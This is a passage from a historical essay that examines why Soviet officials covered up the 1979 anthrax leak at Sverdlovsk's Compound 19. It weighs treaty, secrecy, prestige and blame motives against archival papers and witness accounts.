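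Ronald Reagan's administration used the case much more aggressively. Sverdlovsk became the main basis for its annual claim that Moscow was violating the BWC, the Los Angeles Times reported. Officials also charged that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a claim investigators eventually found to be unsubstantiated. The accusations did not stop Reagan from signing a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

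This evidence concerns a breach that the United States alleged and the Soviet Union denied. Denial helped the Soviet Union by leaving room for doubts that a confession would have ended. Some American allies and independent experts criticized the accusation because they thought the evidence for it was thin. As late as October 1981, American analysts saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had some anthrax for biological warfare, but called it only "possible" that an active weapons program remained at Sverdlovsk.

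Events after October 1989 are a better guide to how other governments would respond to a well-supported accusation. The director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain that month, and British and American officials questioned him. Leitenberg recounts that the two governments asked Moscow to end the program in March 1990. Their leaders and diplomats then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied it existed. Leitenberg mentions no punishment for any of this. Washington and London wanted the program closed, and they had another reason to treat Gorbachev gently because he was making large concessions on nuclear and conventional weapons.

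The officials who ran the program may have feared its closure more than sanctions or embarrassment. The BWC could therefore have given them a reason to hide the accident even without penalties for violating it. Without the treaty, other governments could have protested about the deaths in Sverdlovsk, but they would have had much weaker grounds for demanding that the Soviet Union give up its biological weapons.

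### What Yeltsin's admission cost

Boris Yeltsin made the confession Soviet leaders had avoided. At a summit in February 1992, he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were right and promised to clean up the problem. Leitenberg writes that Washington forced him into a public admission. In April Yeltsin signed one decree promising pensions to the families of the dead and another committing Russia to the BWC. In an interview published on 27 May, he told the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". Few people noticed the interview until a senior Russian official pointed it out to an American reporter.

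Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, Yeltsin said that nobody had asked him. He said he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who telephoned Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. He later learned, he said, that the military had moved the work to another region instead. This account suited Yeltsin because he had been the region's party chief and Russian newspapers had begun to ask what he knew.

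The main penalty for the admission was a demand for access. After more scientists defected, the United States and Britain concluded that the program was still running in September 1992. That month they pushed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open the defense ministry's biological facilities to visits. Negotiations over the visits began in 1993 and ended in 1996. According to Leitenberg, the Russian teams "ran these negotiations into the ground". Three major military laboratories were still closed to visits when he wrote in 2014.

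The United States and the European Union paid to convert the civilian Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to peaceful work, and gained access to them in return. Leitenberg reports no sanctions for the violation Yeltsin had admitted, and says the officers who had run the program kept their posts. The State Department (2025), in its annual report on arms control compliance, lists American sanctions, most recently from May 2024. It describes them as a response to Moscow's chemical and biological weapons activities and does not connect them with the 1992 admission.

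Russia thus admitted a massive violation and received financial help. This doesn't show that Brezhnev could have done the same. Yeltsin was describing the conduct of a state that no longer existed, to governments that wanted his new one to succeed. Brezhnev would have been confessing his own policy to a rival in the middle of the Cold War, and his government had a growing program to lose. The aftermath in 1992 is better evidence of what other governments wanted from a state that confessed. They asked to see Russia's military laboratories. Russia refused, and these accounts record no large penalty for doing so.

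### The return to denial

Russian officials began to back away from the admission within months. In September 1992, the month of the Trilateral Statement, the chairman of the committee that Yeltsin had created to oversee chemical and biological disarmament said he doubted that the infection had come from the military facility, and promised an investigation. Meselson and colleagues noted in 1994 that the investigation's results had not appeared.

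Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, deputy head of the defense ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, went further in a 1998 newspaper interview, which Wampler and Blanton reproduce. He argued that international experts had found four strains of anthrax, that these could not have come from one bomb, and that people had fallen ill 50 km away. But Meselson's explanation did not involve a bomb. The victims at that distance were sheep and a cow, and villagers there told his team that no people had caught anthrax. Yevstigneyev also suggested that a brick factory had burned infected carcasses and spread spores through its chimney. He said that he had compared three explanations on a computer, and that sabotage meant to compromise the institute had scored higher than a leak from the institute or a natural epidemic.

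In the same interview, Yevstigneyev gave most of a lawful explanation for the accident, one that Moscow had never used. He said that Compound 19 had stored only "a few ampoules" of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. He acknowledged that a workshop had once built copies of small American germ bombs, but said that the military had tested them on an island in the Aral Sea to learn how to defend against such weapons. Admitting that some of the anthrax kept for vaccine tests had escaped by accident would have completed the explanation, but he denied that there had been any leak, six years after his president had admitted one.

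If Russia had abandoned its biological weapons by 1998, fear of exposing a treaty breach doesn't explain this denial well. Yeltsin had already exposed the earlier breach, and a leak from vaccine research would not have violated the treaty. Loyalty to the service or concern for its reputation would explain the denial better.

The treaty motive would fit if the program had survived. The State Department assessed in April 2025 that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. Article II requires states to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use, and the department says Russia absorbed the Soviet program and never dismantled it. Russia has also left its military sites out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. If the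 assessment is right, an honest history of Compound 19 would still lead outsiders toward laboratories involved in offensive work.

The 2021 edition of the report made the same finding in nearly identical words, which a bill in the U.S. Congress quotes. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* records that Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, dismissed that edition as "information noise" without conclusive evidence. She had a point about the public evidence. The 2025 edition describes renovations at a military institute near Moscow and years of incomplete declarations, but does not show that Russia is making weapons. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk in the 1980s and wrong about yellow rain, so their present assessment deserves serious attention but is not proof.

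## What Soviet statements and internal papers show about motive

No public record from 1979 shows the officials who chose the cover story discussing their reasons. Historians have to rely on what Soviet diplomats and doctors told foreigners in the 1980s, a few internal papers from 1989 and 1990, and the recollections of people who worked in or near the weapons program.

### What Moscow told foreigners

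Leonid Kraskov's Tass article "A Germ of Lying" appeared on 24 March 1980, soon after Washington first asked about the outbreak. Kraskov argued that anthrax was endemic to the area and had broken out naturally. According to Wampler and Blanton's summary, he also accused the Americans of psychological warfare. Soviet diplomats were just as indignant in private. A University of Maryland (2013) slide deck on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the program counts six or seven formal American approaches under Carter and Reagan, and gives the foreign ministry's replies as "You are harming the BWC" and "You are destroying détente".

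Soviet officials were linking Sverdlovsk to the treaty by 1980. This is weak evidence of motive, because the United States had raised the outbreak as a treaty question, and an innocent government would also have resented a false accusation.

The Soviet legal argument is more revealing. According to the American memo of October 1986, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance*, Moscow refused for years to discuss the outbreak in detail on the grounds that it was a purely internal public health matter, so the duty to consult under the BWC did not apply. This argument depended on blaming spoiled beef, because Article V covers problems in applying the treaty, and an outbreak caused by meat would not be one. A leak from a military laboratory would have been much harder to exclude, even if the laboratory worked only on vaccines, because other governments could have asked whether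 a peaceful purpose justified the amount of anthrax it held.

The meat story thus gave Moscow a legal ground for silence that the vaccine explanation would have weakened. This is the best sign in Soviet officials' public statements that the treaty influenced which story they defended. The legal motive cannot explain where the story came from, since health officials in Sverdlovsk were warning people about meat eleven months before Washington asked any questions.

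American diplomats speculated in April 1980 that Moscow might go further and ask the World Health Organization to investigate, on condition that no foreign specialists visited Sverdlovsk. Einsel (1988) noted in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo to the CIA's deputy director, that the Soviets had not reported the outbreak to the organization before September 1986.

Soviet officials began to say more about the epidemic in 1986. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists a July 1983 proposal for Matthew Meselson to visit the city and a Soviet refusal dated 8 May 1986, less than two weeks after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. At the end of August, Soviet officials invited him to Moscow for three days and gave him a detailed account of the epidemic. They gave similar accounts to the BWC review conference in Geneva in September and to a committee of the US National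 Academy of Sciences in October. In the October memo, a participant in the committee's trip attributed the change to a freer Soviet policy on disasters after Chernobyl and to the approach of the Geneva conference.

The new openness consisted of more detail about the false story, which persuaded him that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true". He advised Washington to stop treating the epidemic as important evidence of a violation, though he wanted it to keep asking about the secret facilities.

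In April 1988 three health ministry officials presented this account in the United States. One was Pyotr Burgasov, who had gone to Sverdlovsk as deputy health minister during the outbreak. The officials said that contaminated feed had infected livestock and that black-market traders had sold the meat. They denied that any soldiers had fallen ill or that the military had played any part. They said a high proportion of the victims were men because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat, and because drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis that made them more susceptible.

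Einsel suspected that a major aim of the tour was to discredit American charges of a BWC violation and to make Washington look intransigent in the Geneva talks on chemical weapons. But he was an intelligence officer guessing at an adversary's intentions, and the order in which Moscow made concessions is better evidence. Einsel noted that the accounts of 1979 and 1980 had mentioned no deaths, or very few, from contaminated meat in a restaurant. By 1988 the figure was 64. According to a State Department cable from May 1989, Moscow also told Washington in August 1988 where a defense ministry microbiology institute had its Sverdlovsk facility, and corrected the information that December. Two years before, the Defense Intelligence Agency had complained that the Soviets never acknowledged the facility.

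By the end of 1988, Moscow had admitted both the deaths and the military laboratory, but still denied any connection between them. Ordinary military secrecy explains this denial less well than it explains the silence of 1979, because the facility's existence was no longer secret. The leak and the kind of work done there were still hidden. Describing that work honestly would have revealed a treaty breach, though admitting the leak would also have embarrassed the military.

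### The Katayev papers

Vitaly Katayev worked on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee under Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the military-industrial complex. He kept technical notebooks and thousands of pages of official memos, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 history, which draws on them. His papers also include drafts of Central Committee resolutions and directives to Soviet arms negotiators, according to the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. Katayev was therefore well placed to see what ministries proposed and how others replied.

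The program was still running when officials wrote these papers. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo was discussing biological weapons by November 1986, prompted by talks on a chemical weapons treaty that was expected to bring on-site visits. The Politburo set an 18-month schedule for destroying the stockpiles and weapon-filling lines. The defense ministry and Biopreparat obtained extensions into 1990, and advanced research never stopped. In July 1989, the head of Biopreparat was still praising biological weapons to a Politburo commission as the poor man's atom bomb, according to notes by Katayev reproduced in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011) presentation.

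The first paper about Sverdlovsk is an internal reference note of 19 December 1989. The laboratory director Vladimir Pasechnik had defected about eight weeks earlier, and officials expected awkward questions. According to Hoffman's summary, the note records persistent questions from abroad and at home, a high-level discussion of how to respond, and a decision to keep blaming natural causes. Its drafter also hinted that the military compound might have been involved. Officials therefore chose to continue the lie when they had good reason to think it might fail. The summary gives no reason for their choice.

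On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution. It proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the United States about the accident and other biological weapons questions. The proposal was modest and did not admit a leak, but it came from the ministry that would have had to face foreign anger over a treaty breach. If fear of that anger had been the main reason for concealment, the diplomats should have been the most cautious. They may have been bolder because they knew less. The slides name only four people who "know everything" about the program in 1990, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was not among them.

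On 10 January, Defense Minister Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. He also wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound. If nothing had gone wrong there, information about the outbreak should have supported the Soviet claims rather than contradicted them. His objection makes more sense if he knew that honest answers about Sverdlovsk would point to the weapons program. However, the draft also covered other biological weapons questions, and he may have been thinking mainly of those.

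Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, gave way the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the language was removed from the resolution. His quick retreat shows that the Foreign Ministry would not fight the Defense Ministry over Sverdlovsk, but not that Yazov's argument had convinced him.

Two Central Committee staffers, one of them Katayev, then commented that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. The draft was an internal document, so their complaint was apparently about what he had told other Soviet officials. This is the clearest evidence of the secrecy motive in the collection. A rule against discussing a weapon with uncleared colleagues can apply just as well to a lawful weapon. Urban (1993) reported in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* that Grigory Berdennikov, a diplomat who handled the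 Western protests, later called the program "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union".

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990, saying their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev about the program the next day, at Gorbachev's request. The slides quote him as stating that by 1985 the military had "12 recipes and means for using them". Gorbachev had therefore been told in writing about a weapons program before his foreign minister denied it that summer.

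Zaikov's letter was also misleading. Hoffman calls it very selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another, their president and the world. The slides mention some disinformation and a claim that the United States was doing the same work. Fear of foreign governments is a poor explanation for misleading Gorbachev in a private letter. Zaikov may have wanted to protect the program from a president who could close it, or the military may have misled Zaikov too.

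Officials from Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw the arms industry drafted a reply to the protest. Alibek took it to Karpov, who, by Alibek's account, said he knew "none of what is written here is true". This is first-hand testimony that a senior diplomat knew the reply was false, but it is not evidence of why he went along with it.

When British prime minister Margaret Thatcher raised the matter on 8 June, Gorbachev was less categorical. "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction," he told her, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presentation. This was close to the lawful explanation that Moscow had never used for Sverdlovsk. But in public and in formal replies, the Soviet Union continued to deny having an offensive program.

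Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to draft what Shevardnadze would tell US secretary of state James Baker on 1 August. His talking points survive in full translation as *Biological weapons*. Shevardnadze was to say that the Soviet Union took the American questions seriously "because our state's credibility and prestige are at issue", that no activity "at the present time" breached the BWC, and that "We have no biological weapons." He also offered to let American experts visit, and even work at, any biological facility named in the American memo. He said that his government was considering criminal penalties for violating the BWC.

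The reference to prestige is weak evidence for the prestige motive, because diplomats use such language to show that they take a complaint seriously. It is also consistent with either motive, since the state whose prestige was at stake had been accused of breaking a treaty. The talking points do not mention Sverdlovsk. They are good evidence that the government was lying about compliance in August 1990, but only indirect evidence of why it had lied about the accident.

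The offer of visits suggests that Soviet officials thought they could hide the program from inspectors. The military was already removing evidence. According to the slides, it removed machines for filling bomblets and destroyed the weapons stockpile between 1989 and 1991. British and American experts first visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive. He was one of the few participants who came close to confessing, but he gave no reason for the lie.

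Three weeks after the meeting with Baker, the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta published *Military Secret* (Zenova 1990), which blamed the outbreak on a secret military facility and called for an investigation. Soviet citizens could then read the accusation in their own press while their government still denied the program to Washington. That contrast fits the treaty motive, which mainly concerns foreign governments. But the article also reported that the military was still trying to cover up the accident in Sverdlovsk itself, which it would have had little reason to do if only foreigners mattered.

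### What insiders knew and what they had heard

Alibek has said more than any other insider about why Moscow lied, but he learned most of what he knew about the accident from army officers years later. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that nobody wanted to cause a panic or alert outsiders. He adds that the truth would have caused an international crisis and severely embarrassed Soviet leaders, many of whom did not know that the country was producing biological weapons.

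Alibek does not mention the BWC in this explanation, though he had put it first in his television interview. The two accounts are compatible, because a treaty breach would have helped make the accident an international crisis. Still, his changing emphasis suggests that he was reconstructing the motive rather than reporting a reason someone had given him.

Some of what Alibek writes about the aftermath is first-hand. In February 1981 he showed a production building to General Vladimir Lebedinsky, the new commander of the army's biological weapons directorate, and a senior Party official named Shakhov. Lebedinsky joked about how much glass the building used to contain a few germs. Shakhov answered that more glass might have prevented what happened at Sverdlovsk, and the general turned pale. The exchange shows that two years after the accident the Party privately blamed the military for it,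 but not that fear of such blame had led anyone to hide the accident, since the Party already knew.

Alibek is also not reliable on every point. He wrote that the army planned to load the Sverdlovsk strain of anthrax into SS-18 missiles aimed at Western cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody ever completed or tested a system for delivering germs by SS-18, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book. This possible error concerns weapons rather than motive, but it is a reason to look for other witnesses.

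People could hide an accident because of the treaty's ban only if they knew about the ban. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work violated the BWC, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Other Biopreparat scientists made similar claims. Pravda, the main Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect but did not print the treaty articles that contained its main prohibitions.

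Defense ministry scientists were better informed. According to the University of Maryland slides, their superiors told them about the BWC and said that the Americans were violating it too. Compound 19 was a defense ministry institute, so at least some of its staff probably knew in 1979 that their work was illegal. The wish to hide a treaty violation could therefore have influenced officers there as well as leaders in Moscow. It is less likely to have motivated the local doctors and meat inspectors who first spread the cover story.

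The generals who ran the military program would know more than Alibek, but those who have spoken publicly mostly deny that there was anything to hide, and their denials don't help explain why the state concealed the leak. One of them, Stanislav Petrov, was still blaming foreign saboteurs in 2001. *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve, 2001) claimed that anthrax strains from South Africa and North America had killed nearly 50 Soviet citizens.

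Historians have had to infer the motive as well. Guillemin attributes the military's silence to a wish to protect its secrets. Hoffman's papers support that reading for 1990, but also show Yazov worrying about what foreigners would conclude. The slides on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book argue more broadly that in authoritarian states, an agency that controls a secret program will lie to the rest of the government, and that a government whose agencies hide things from each other is unlikely to be open with outsiders. On that view, such a state would conceal an accident with or without a treaty. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet scientists, but say they could not definitively establish even why the state wanted the weapons.

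### The missing record of 1979

According to Leitenberg, the available Central Committee documents on biological weapons date from 1986 to 1992. The earlier papers are still classified, and some evidence may no longer exist, since army officers told Alibek that the KGB had destroyed hospital records and pathologists' reports. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in 1979, died in 1982, and Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and KGB chief Yuri Andropov died in 1984. None of them publicly explained the decision.

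The papers of 1990 are a poor substitute because they record different officials facing a different choice. Yazov, Zaikov, Shevardnadze and Gorbachev had all taken up their 1990 posts after the accident. Sverdlovsk had stopped producing anthrax, and they knew that a defector had already described much of the program to the British, so silence could protect less than it had in 1979. In April 1979, Compound 19 was the only active production site for anthrax weapons, according to Alibek, and no foreign government had asked about it.

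These differences make the treaty motive more plausible for 1979 in one respect, because an honest account could have exposed a violation that other governments did not yet know about. But military secrecy would also have been a stronger reason to hide the same facts in 1979. We cannot tell from the later papers how officials weighed the two motives.

### Whether protecting an old lie counts as a treaty motive

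Yazov's objection is the closest thing in the papers to a decision-maker's stated reason for hiding the truth about Sverdlovsk. He wanted to avoid contradicting earlier Soviet claims. Whether his reason counts as a treaty motive depends partly on why the Soviet Union had made those claims.

The strongest link to the treaty is the Soviet Union's statement, when it ratified the BWC in 1975, that it had no biological weapons and nothing to declare. An honest exchange in 1990 could have revealed that this was false and that the violation had continued ever since. Yazov could hardly have protected the 1975 claim without also hiding the breach, so in that sense his reason was a treaty motive, even if he never mentioned a penalty.

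But Yazov, at least as Hoffman summarizes his memo, was defending the claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, which went further than the treaty required. Having them before the BWC took effect in March 1975 would not have been a violation, and the United States had openly possessed such weapons before it renounced them. A Soviet government worried only about the treaty could have admitted to its earlier program and lied only about what came after. Denying that it had ever had the weapons also protected military secrets and the Soviet Union's image as a country that had never wanted them.

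The evidence for the treaty motive is weaker on the counterfactual test. In the model described earlier, a state that has told a cover story can have reason to keep lying even if its program was always lawful. The Soviet government had spent ten years blaming a military accident on meat, so Yazov would have had a reason to object even without a treaty. The BWC gave him more to lose, but we cannot tell from his memo whether it changed the decision.

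Yazov's reasons apply only in part to April 1979. Nobody had yet lied to a foreign government about the outbreak, so officials had no cover story to stay consistent with. But a leak from an anthrax weapons plant would have contradicted the 1975 declaration. Officials who remembered that declaration had one of Yazov's reasons for silence from the first day, but no public record shows that any of them raised it.

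## Prestige, military secrecy and domestic blame at Sverdlovsk

Doctors in Sverdlovsk were the first people to get a false answer about the outbreak, before anyone had diagnosed anthrax. B. Zislin, the region's chief anesthesiologist, told Zenova that he saw several patients at Hospital No. 20 with the same fast-moving illness, which he did not recognize. He telephoned the regional health department and asked that the military say whether it had caused the illness. Half an hour later someone called back to say that everything was fine with the military.

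Zislin gave this account from memory eleven years later, and the health department may have reassured him without checking with anyone. If he was right, someone denied military involvement to a doctor with dying patients about eleven months before Washington raised the treaty with Moscow. The best evidence for the other motives comes from these first weeks.

### What the military knew and what it told doctors

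It is unclear how soon the military understood what had happened. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers noticed the missing filter shortly after the release, but he was not there. A retired counterintelligence officer gave a similar account to Alexander Pashkov, a Sverdlovsk journalist, for a 1992 documentary. According to a 2021 New York Times report, the officer said that telephone intercepts at the laboratory had revealed the mistake. If so, the security services did not depend on the laboratory's commanders to learn of it.

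People who knew that spores had escaped may not have expected anyone to die, but that excuse weakened within days, as patients began to die in the city's hospitals. Civilian doctors did not know what they were treating. The opening of Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, which AbeBooks reproduces, describes a night shift at Hospital No. 20 on 5 April in which four patients died. N. Bezrukov, who ran a resuscitation unit there, told Zenova that the first six dead were buried with a diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia. He and his staff stayed at the hospital because they were afraid of infecting their families, though any microbiologist at Compound 19 could have told them that anthrax does not spread from person to person.

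The doctors worked out the diagnosis themselves. On 10 April, Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist, autopsied a reservist who had trained at Compound 32. She and her colleagues searched their textbooks for a disease that could explain the damage and concluded that it looked like anthrax.

Some doctors also worked out the source of the epidemic. One, whom Zenova calls only N. A., described comparing a map of the patients' locations with the usual wind directions and seeing that they pointed to the military installation. N. A. belonged to the emergency commission that managed the epidemic but got no information from the military. When members asked questions, officials told them "very politely, but very firmly" that it would be better to keep silent.

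The treatment of N. A. is strong evidence for the secrecy motive. A government worried only about foreign accusations could have told a few senior doctors the truth and sworn them to silence, which would have helped their patients at little risk. A military that told nobody without clearance would be expected to keep even commission members ignorant. Their ignorance would also have suited commanders who feared blame.

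### How officials adopted the meat story

Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister, came from Moscow to take charge. According to Hoffman, he had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s. On the afternoon of 12 April, the infectious disease specialist Vladimir Nikiforov gathered the doctors who had treated or autopsied patients and agreed with Abramova that the disease was anthrax. Burgasov then declared that the source was contaminated meat from a village about 15 km from the city, and nobody objected.

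The public soon heard much the same thing. The first newspaper articles Zenova found about weakened livestock and possible infection appeared on 13 April, four days after the earliest deaths she could trace at Hospital No. 20. She concluded that officials had issued the warnings to explain deaths that had already happened. The order of events alone does not prove this, because honest officials would also have issued warnings after a diagnosis.

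*Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records a different chronology, given by Burgasov, Nikiforov and their colleagues. They said Nikiforov had arrived on 6 April and made a provisional diagnosis of anthrax the next day. If that is true, Moscow's specialists suspected anthrax for several days while local doctors were still guessing at the cause. The officials also gave Meselson a report on the outbreak signed by Burgasov and dated 25 May 1979. If it is genuine, the ministry had a formal account about five months before the first émigré report.

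By 1986 the meat story had become very detailed. The officials traced every human case to a single 29-ton lot of animal feed, made from slaughterhouse waste at a plant in Aramil, southeast of the city. Private livestock owners had supposedly bought it between 25 and 29 March. Burgasov could hardly have known all this on 12 April, when laboratory tests had just confirmed anthrax in people. He may have made a reasonable guess from the sick animals south of the city, but he was also one of the few people in the room who knew what kind of work Compound 19 had done.

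Viktor Romanenko, then a researcher at the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues knew the official explanation was "utter nonsense". He could tell from the timing and distribution of the cases that people had breathed in spores from a single release. His service still spent months seizing and testing meat.

Other parts of the response fitted an airborne release better than bad meat. Zenova reports that crews washed roofs and sidewalks with soap, removed topsoil and laid asphalt on previously unpaved ground, and that people in protective clothing took samples near the compound. The vaccination campaign concentrated on the southern district around the compound, where 42,065 people received injections, according to notes by Margarita Ilyenko, a hospital chief. Leaflets dated 18 April warned residents about meat, but the symptoms they listed began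 with headache, fever, cold and cough, followed by abdominal pain. Some of the people directing the response probably suspected the true cause and tried to protect residents without telling them, while others may just have been cautious about a frightening disease.

### The silencing of witnesses

The KGB removed medical records and also demanded silence from at least one survivor. Raisa Smirnova, a ceramics factory worker who spent a week unconscious in the hospital, told the New York Times that before she could go home, KGB agents had her sign a document forbidding her to talk about the events for 25 years. CBS News describes a family whom police escorted to a relative's burial, where the family saw a coffin packed with chlorinated lime and sealed in plastic. Doctors told them that anthrax had killed their relative, but nobody told them how or why. Another family told Zenova that people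 had come for a woman's death certificate, which gave pneumonia as the cause, and that the family had refused to hand it over.

These measures began before any foreign government asked about the outbreak, but a foreign journalist may have asked while it was under way. Pashkov told the New York Times that one of its correspondents had telephoned his newspaper, *Evening Sverdlovsk*, during the outbreak, and that the editor then told staff to stop answering long-distance calls. Zenova, who also worked there, remembered a call from an American reporter too. Both may have misremembered the date. Zenova remembered a foreign radio report of a "bacteriological explosion" from that spring, but Wampler and Blanton date the first reports abroad to October. The call may therefore have come in early 1980, when newspapers around the world were covering the story.

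Foreigners also lived in Sverdlovsk that spring. The Soviet officials gave Meselson a list of them that included Donald Ellis, an American exchange scientist. Ellis worked at a research institute there from mid-April to mid-May and returned with his family from mid-June to the end of July. He was probably the American professor who, according to Wampler and Blanton, reported seeing nothing extraordinary. Officials had reason to keep the news from him, but they let him into the city while people were still dying, perhaps because they worried that cancelling his visit would attract attention. Even so, his presence suggests that they cared more about controlling residents than about keeping every possible foreign witness away.

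The concealment therefore first deceived Soviet doctors and residents. The treaty could still have influenced it, because officials could foresee that news might reach other governments, and a 25-year pledge could help prevent that. But the treaty is not needed to explain the officials' early conduct.

### Who could expect blame

The commanders of Compound 19 had an obvious reason to hide the leak because their staff had left out the filter. They could hide it from the city as long as the military backed them, but they probably could not hide it from Moscow for long. A CIA report from January 1980 said that Defense Minister Ustinov and Health Minister Boris Petrovsky had visited Sverdlovsk. Once Ustinov knew, the commanders could no longer protect themselves by deceiving him. Fear of blame could still explain why the Defense Ministry hid its responsibility from civilian agencies and the public.

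The meat story moved the blame elsewhere. By 1986 the official list of culprits included the Aramil plant, private owners who had slaughtered sick animals, illegal meat sellers and veterinary inspectors. The plant had supposedly kept no sterilization records and moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. The story also made Burgasov's ministry look good, because it credited the ministry's doctors with heroic efforts against an almost always fatal disease. This closely fits the domestic-blame motive, under which an agency admits other people's mistakes before its own. But it does not show that Burgasov invented the story to shift blame. He had not caused the leak, and his past at the compound makes loyalty or secrecy at least as likely a reason.

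Boris Yeltsin had little reason to invent the meat story. It shifted blame from the army to people in the region he ran, and as regional Party chief he had more responsibility for local food plants and inspectors than for a Defense Ministry laboratory. However, the Party controlled the local newspapers that spread the story.

Yeltsin's own account of what he knew is hard to follow. In 1992 he claimed to have gone to KGB chief Andropov, who then ordered Ustinov to scrap the weapons plant. Andropov left the KGB in 1982, so this must have happened by then. But Alexey Yablokov, Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, recalled in a letter to Meselson (Yablokov, 1994) that he showed Yeltsin documents about the military cause after a member of parliament raised the case in 1991. He remembered Yeltsin saying something like "I understand now" and that "they" had deceived him at the time.

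Yeltsin would hardly have needed those documents if he had already persuaded Andropov to close the plant because of the leak. Both accounts can be true if he learned of the weapons work by 1982 but found out only later that it had caused the epidemic. Andropov's supposed order is also odd, because both he and Ustinov were Politburo members and Andropov was not Ustinov's superior. Production did leave Sverdlovsk, but that does not show who ordered the move. By either account, Yeltsin knew that the army was developing germ weapons in his city and said nothing publicly for at least ten years, so by the 1990s he had to explain his own silence.

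### The honor of the country

Of the people who worked on the cover-up, Romanenko stated the prestige motive most clearly. He told the New York Times that officials understood they had to get "as far away as possible from the biological-weapons theory", and that "the task was to defend the honor of the country." The newspaper mentioned the treaty alongside his remarks, but he spoke of honor in the words it quoted. He was recalling the events 42 years later, when he would have known about the international dispute.

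The Soviet Union had presented itself as an opponent of such weapons. In 1977 the magazine *Nash Sovremennik* published a translation of *Vector*, an American novel about deaths in a town, inspired by a 1968 incident in which thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah. Zenova quotes the magazine's editors as recommending the book because it "truthfully reveals" the inhumanity of the American military-industrial complex. Two years later, people in a Soviet city were dying much as the novel's characters had. Admitting the cause would have been humiliating even if no treaty had banned the weapons.

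Prestige is a less convincing explanation for the details of the meat story. Soviet officials told Meselson about food shortages, a filthy processing plant, a black market in diseased meat and the largest outbreak of human anthrax on record in the Soviet Union. A government chiefly concerned with its reputation for public health would not willingly have told an American scientist all this. By 1986, the officials evidently considered poor sanitation less embarrassing than germ weapons. Prestige better explains the earlier attempt to make the epidemic look small, when Nikiforov and a colleague reported only "isolated" human cases in a Soviet medical journal in 1980.

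### What officials had to fear from the public

By 1990 Soviet newspapers could investigate the outbreak, as they could not have in 1979, and the military responded by denying the leak again. That spring the regional newspaper *Uralsky Rabochy* published an article by a journalist who had visited Compound 19 with a delegation. Colonel A. Kharechko, head of the compound's epidemiology section, told him that the rumors had no basis, mainly because the compound had never had an explosion. Zenova replied that it made no difference to the victims whether the cause was an explosion or an exhaust leak. The compound also had to finance itself by then and wanted civilian customers, according to the article, so it had a commercial reason to deny the leak.

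In an August article, Zenova asked parliament to set up a commission and demanded that "the guilty should be called guilty." Another magazine, *Rodina*, published an investigation by Sergey Parfenov in October. CIA analysts thought in September that the recent cleanup of the Sverdlovsk facility might prevent a thorough inquiry. Yablokov (1991) later told Yeltsin that, according to the KGB, a government resolution of 4 December 1990 had led to the destruction of the documents needed to establish a military cause. The resolution came less than four months after Zenova's article and only weeks before British and American experts first visited Soviet biological facilities. Officials may have wanted to keep the records from domestic investigators or from the foreign experts.

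Money was another concern, though a small one. L. P. Mishustina, the member of parliament for Sverdlovsk whose letter Yeltsin had passed to Yablokov, said in that 1991 letter, *A Deputy's Request*, that each bereaved family had received 50 rubles. She asked for an official investigation and wanted the military, which she called "the most wealthy institution", to compensate the families. Yablokov proposed treating them like the families of war victims. Yeltsin signed the resulting pension law on 4 April 1992, but its title referred only to people who had died after catching anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979. According to Wampler and Blanton, the promised increases had apparently still not been paid by 2001.

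This evidence helps explain the denials of 1990 better than the silence of 1979. When the spores escaped, officials had no free press or independent parliament to fear, but they had reason to fear panic and the residents who suspected the compound almost immediately. Only their superiors could punish them, and many of those superiors soon had their own secrets to protect.

### The case for the treaty

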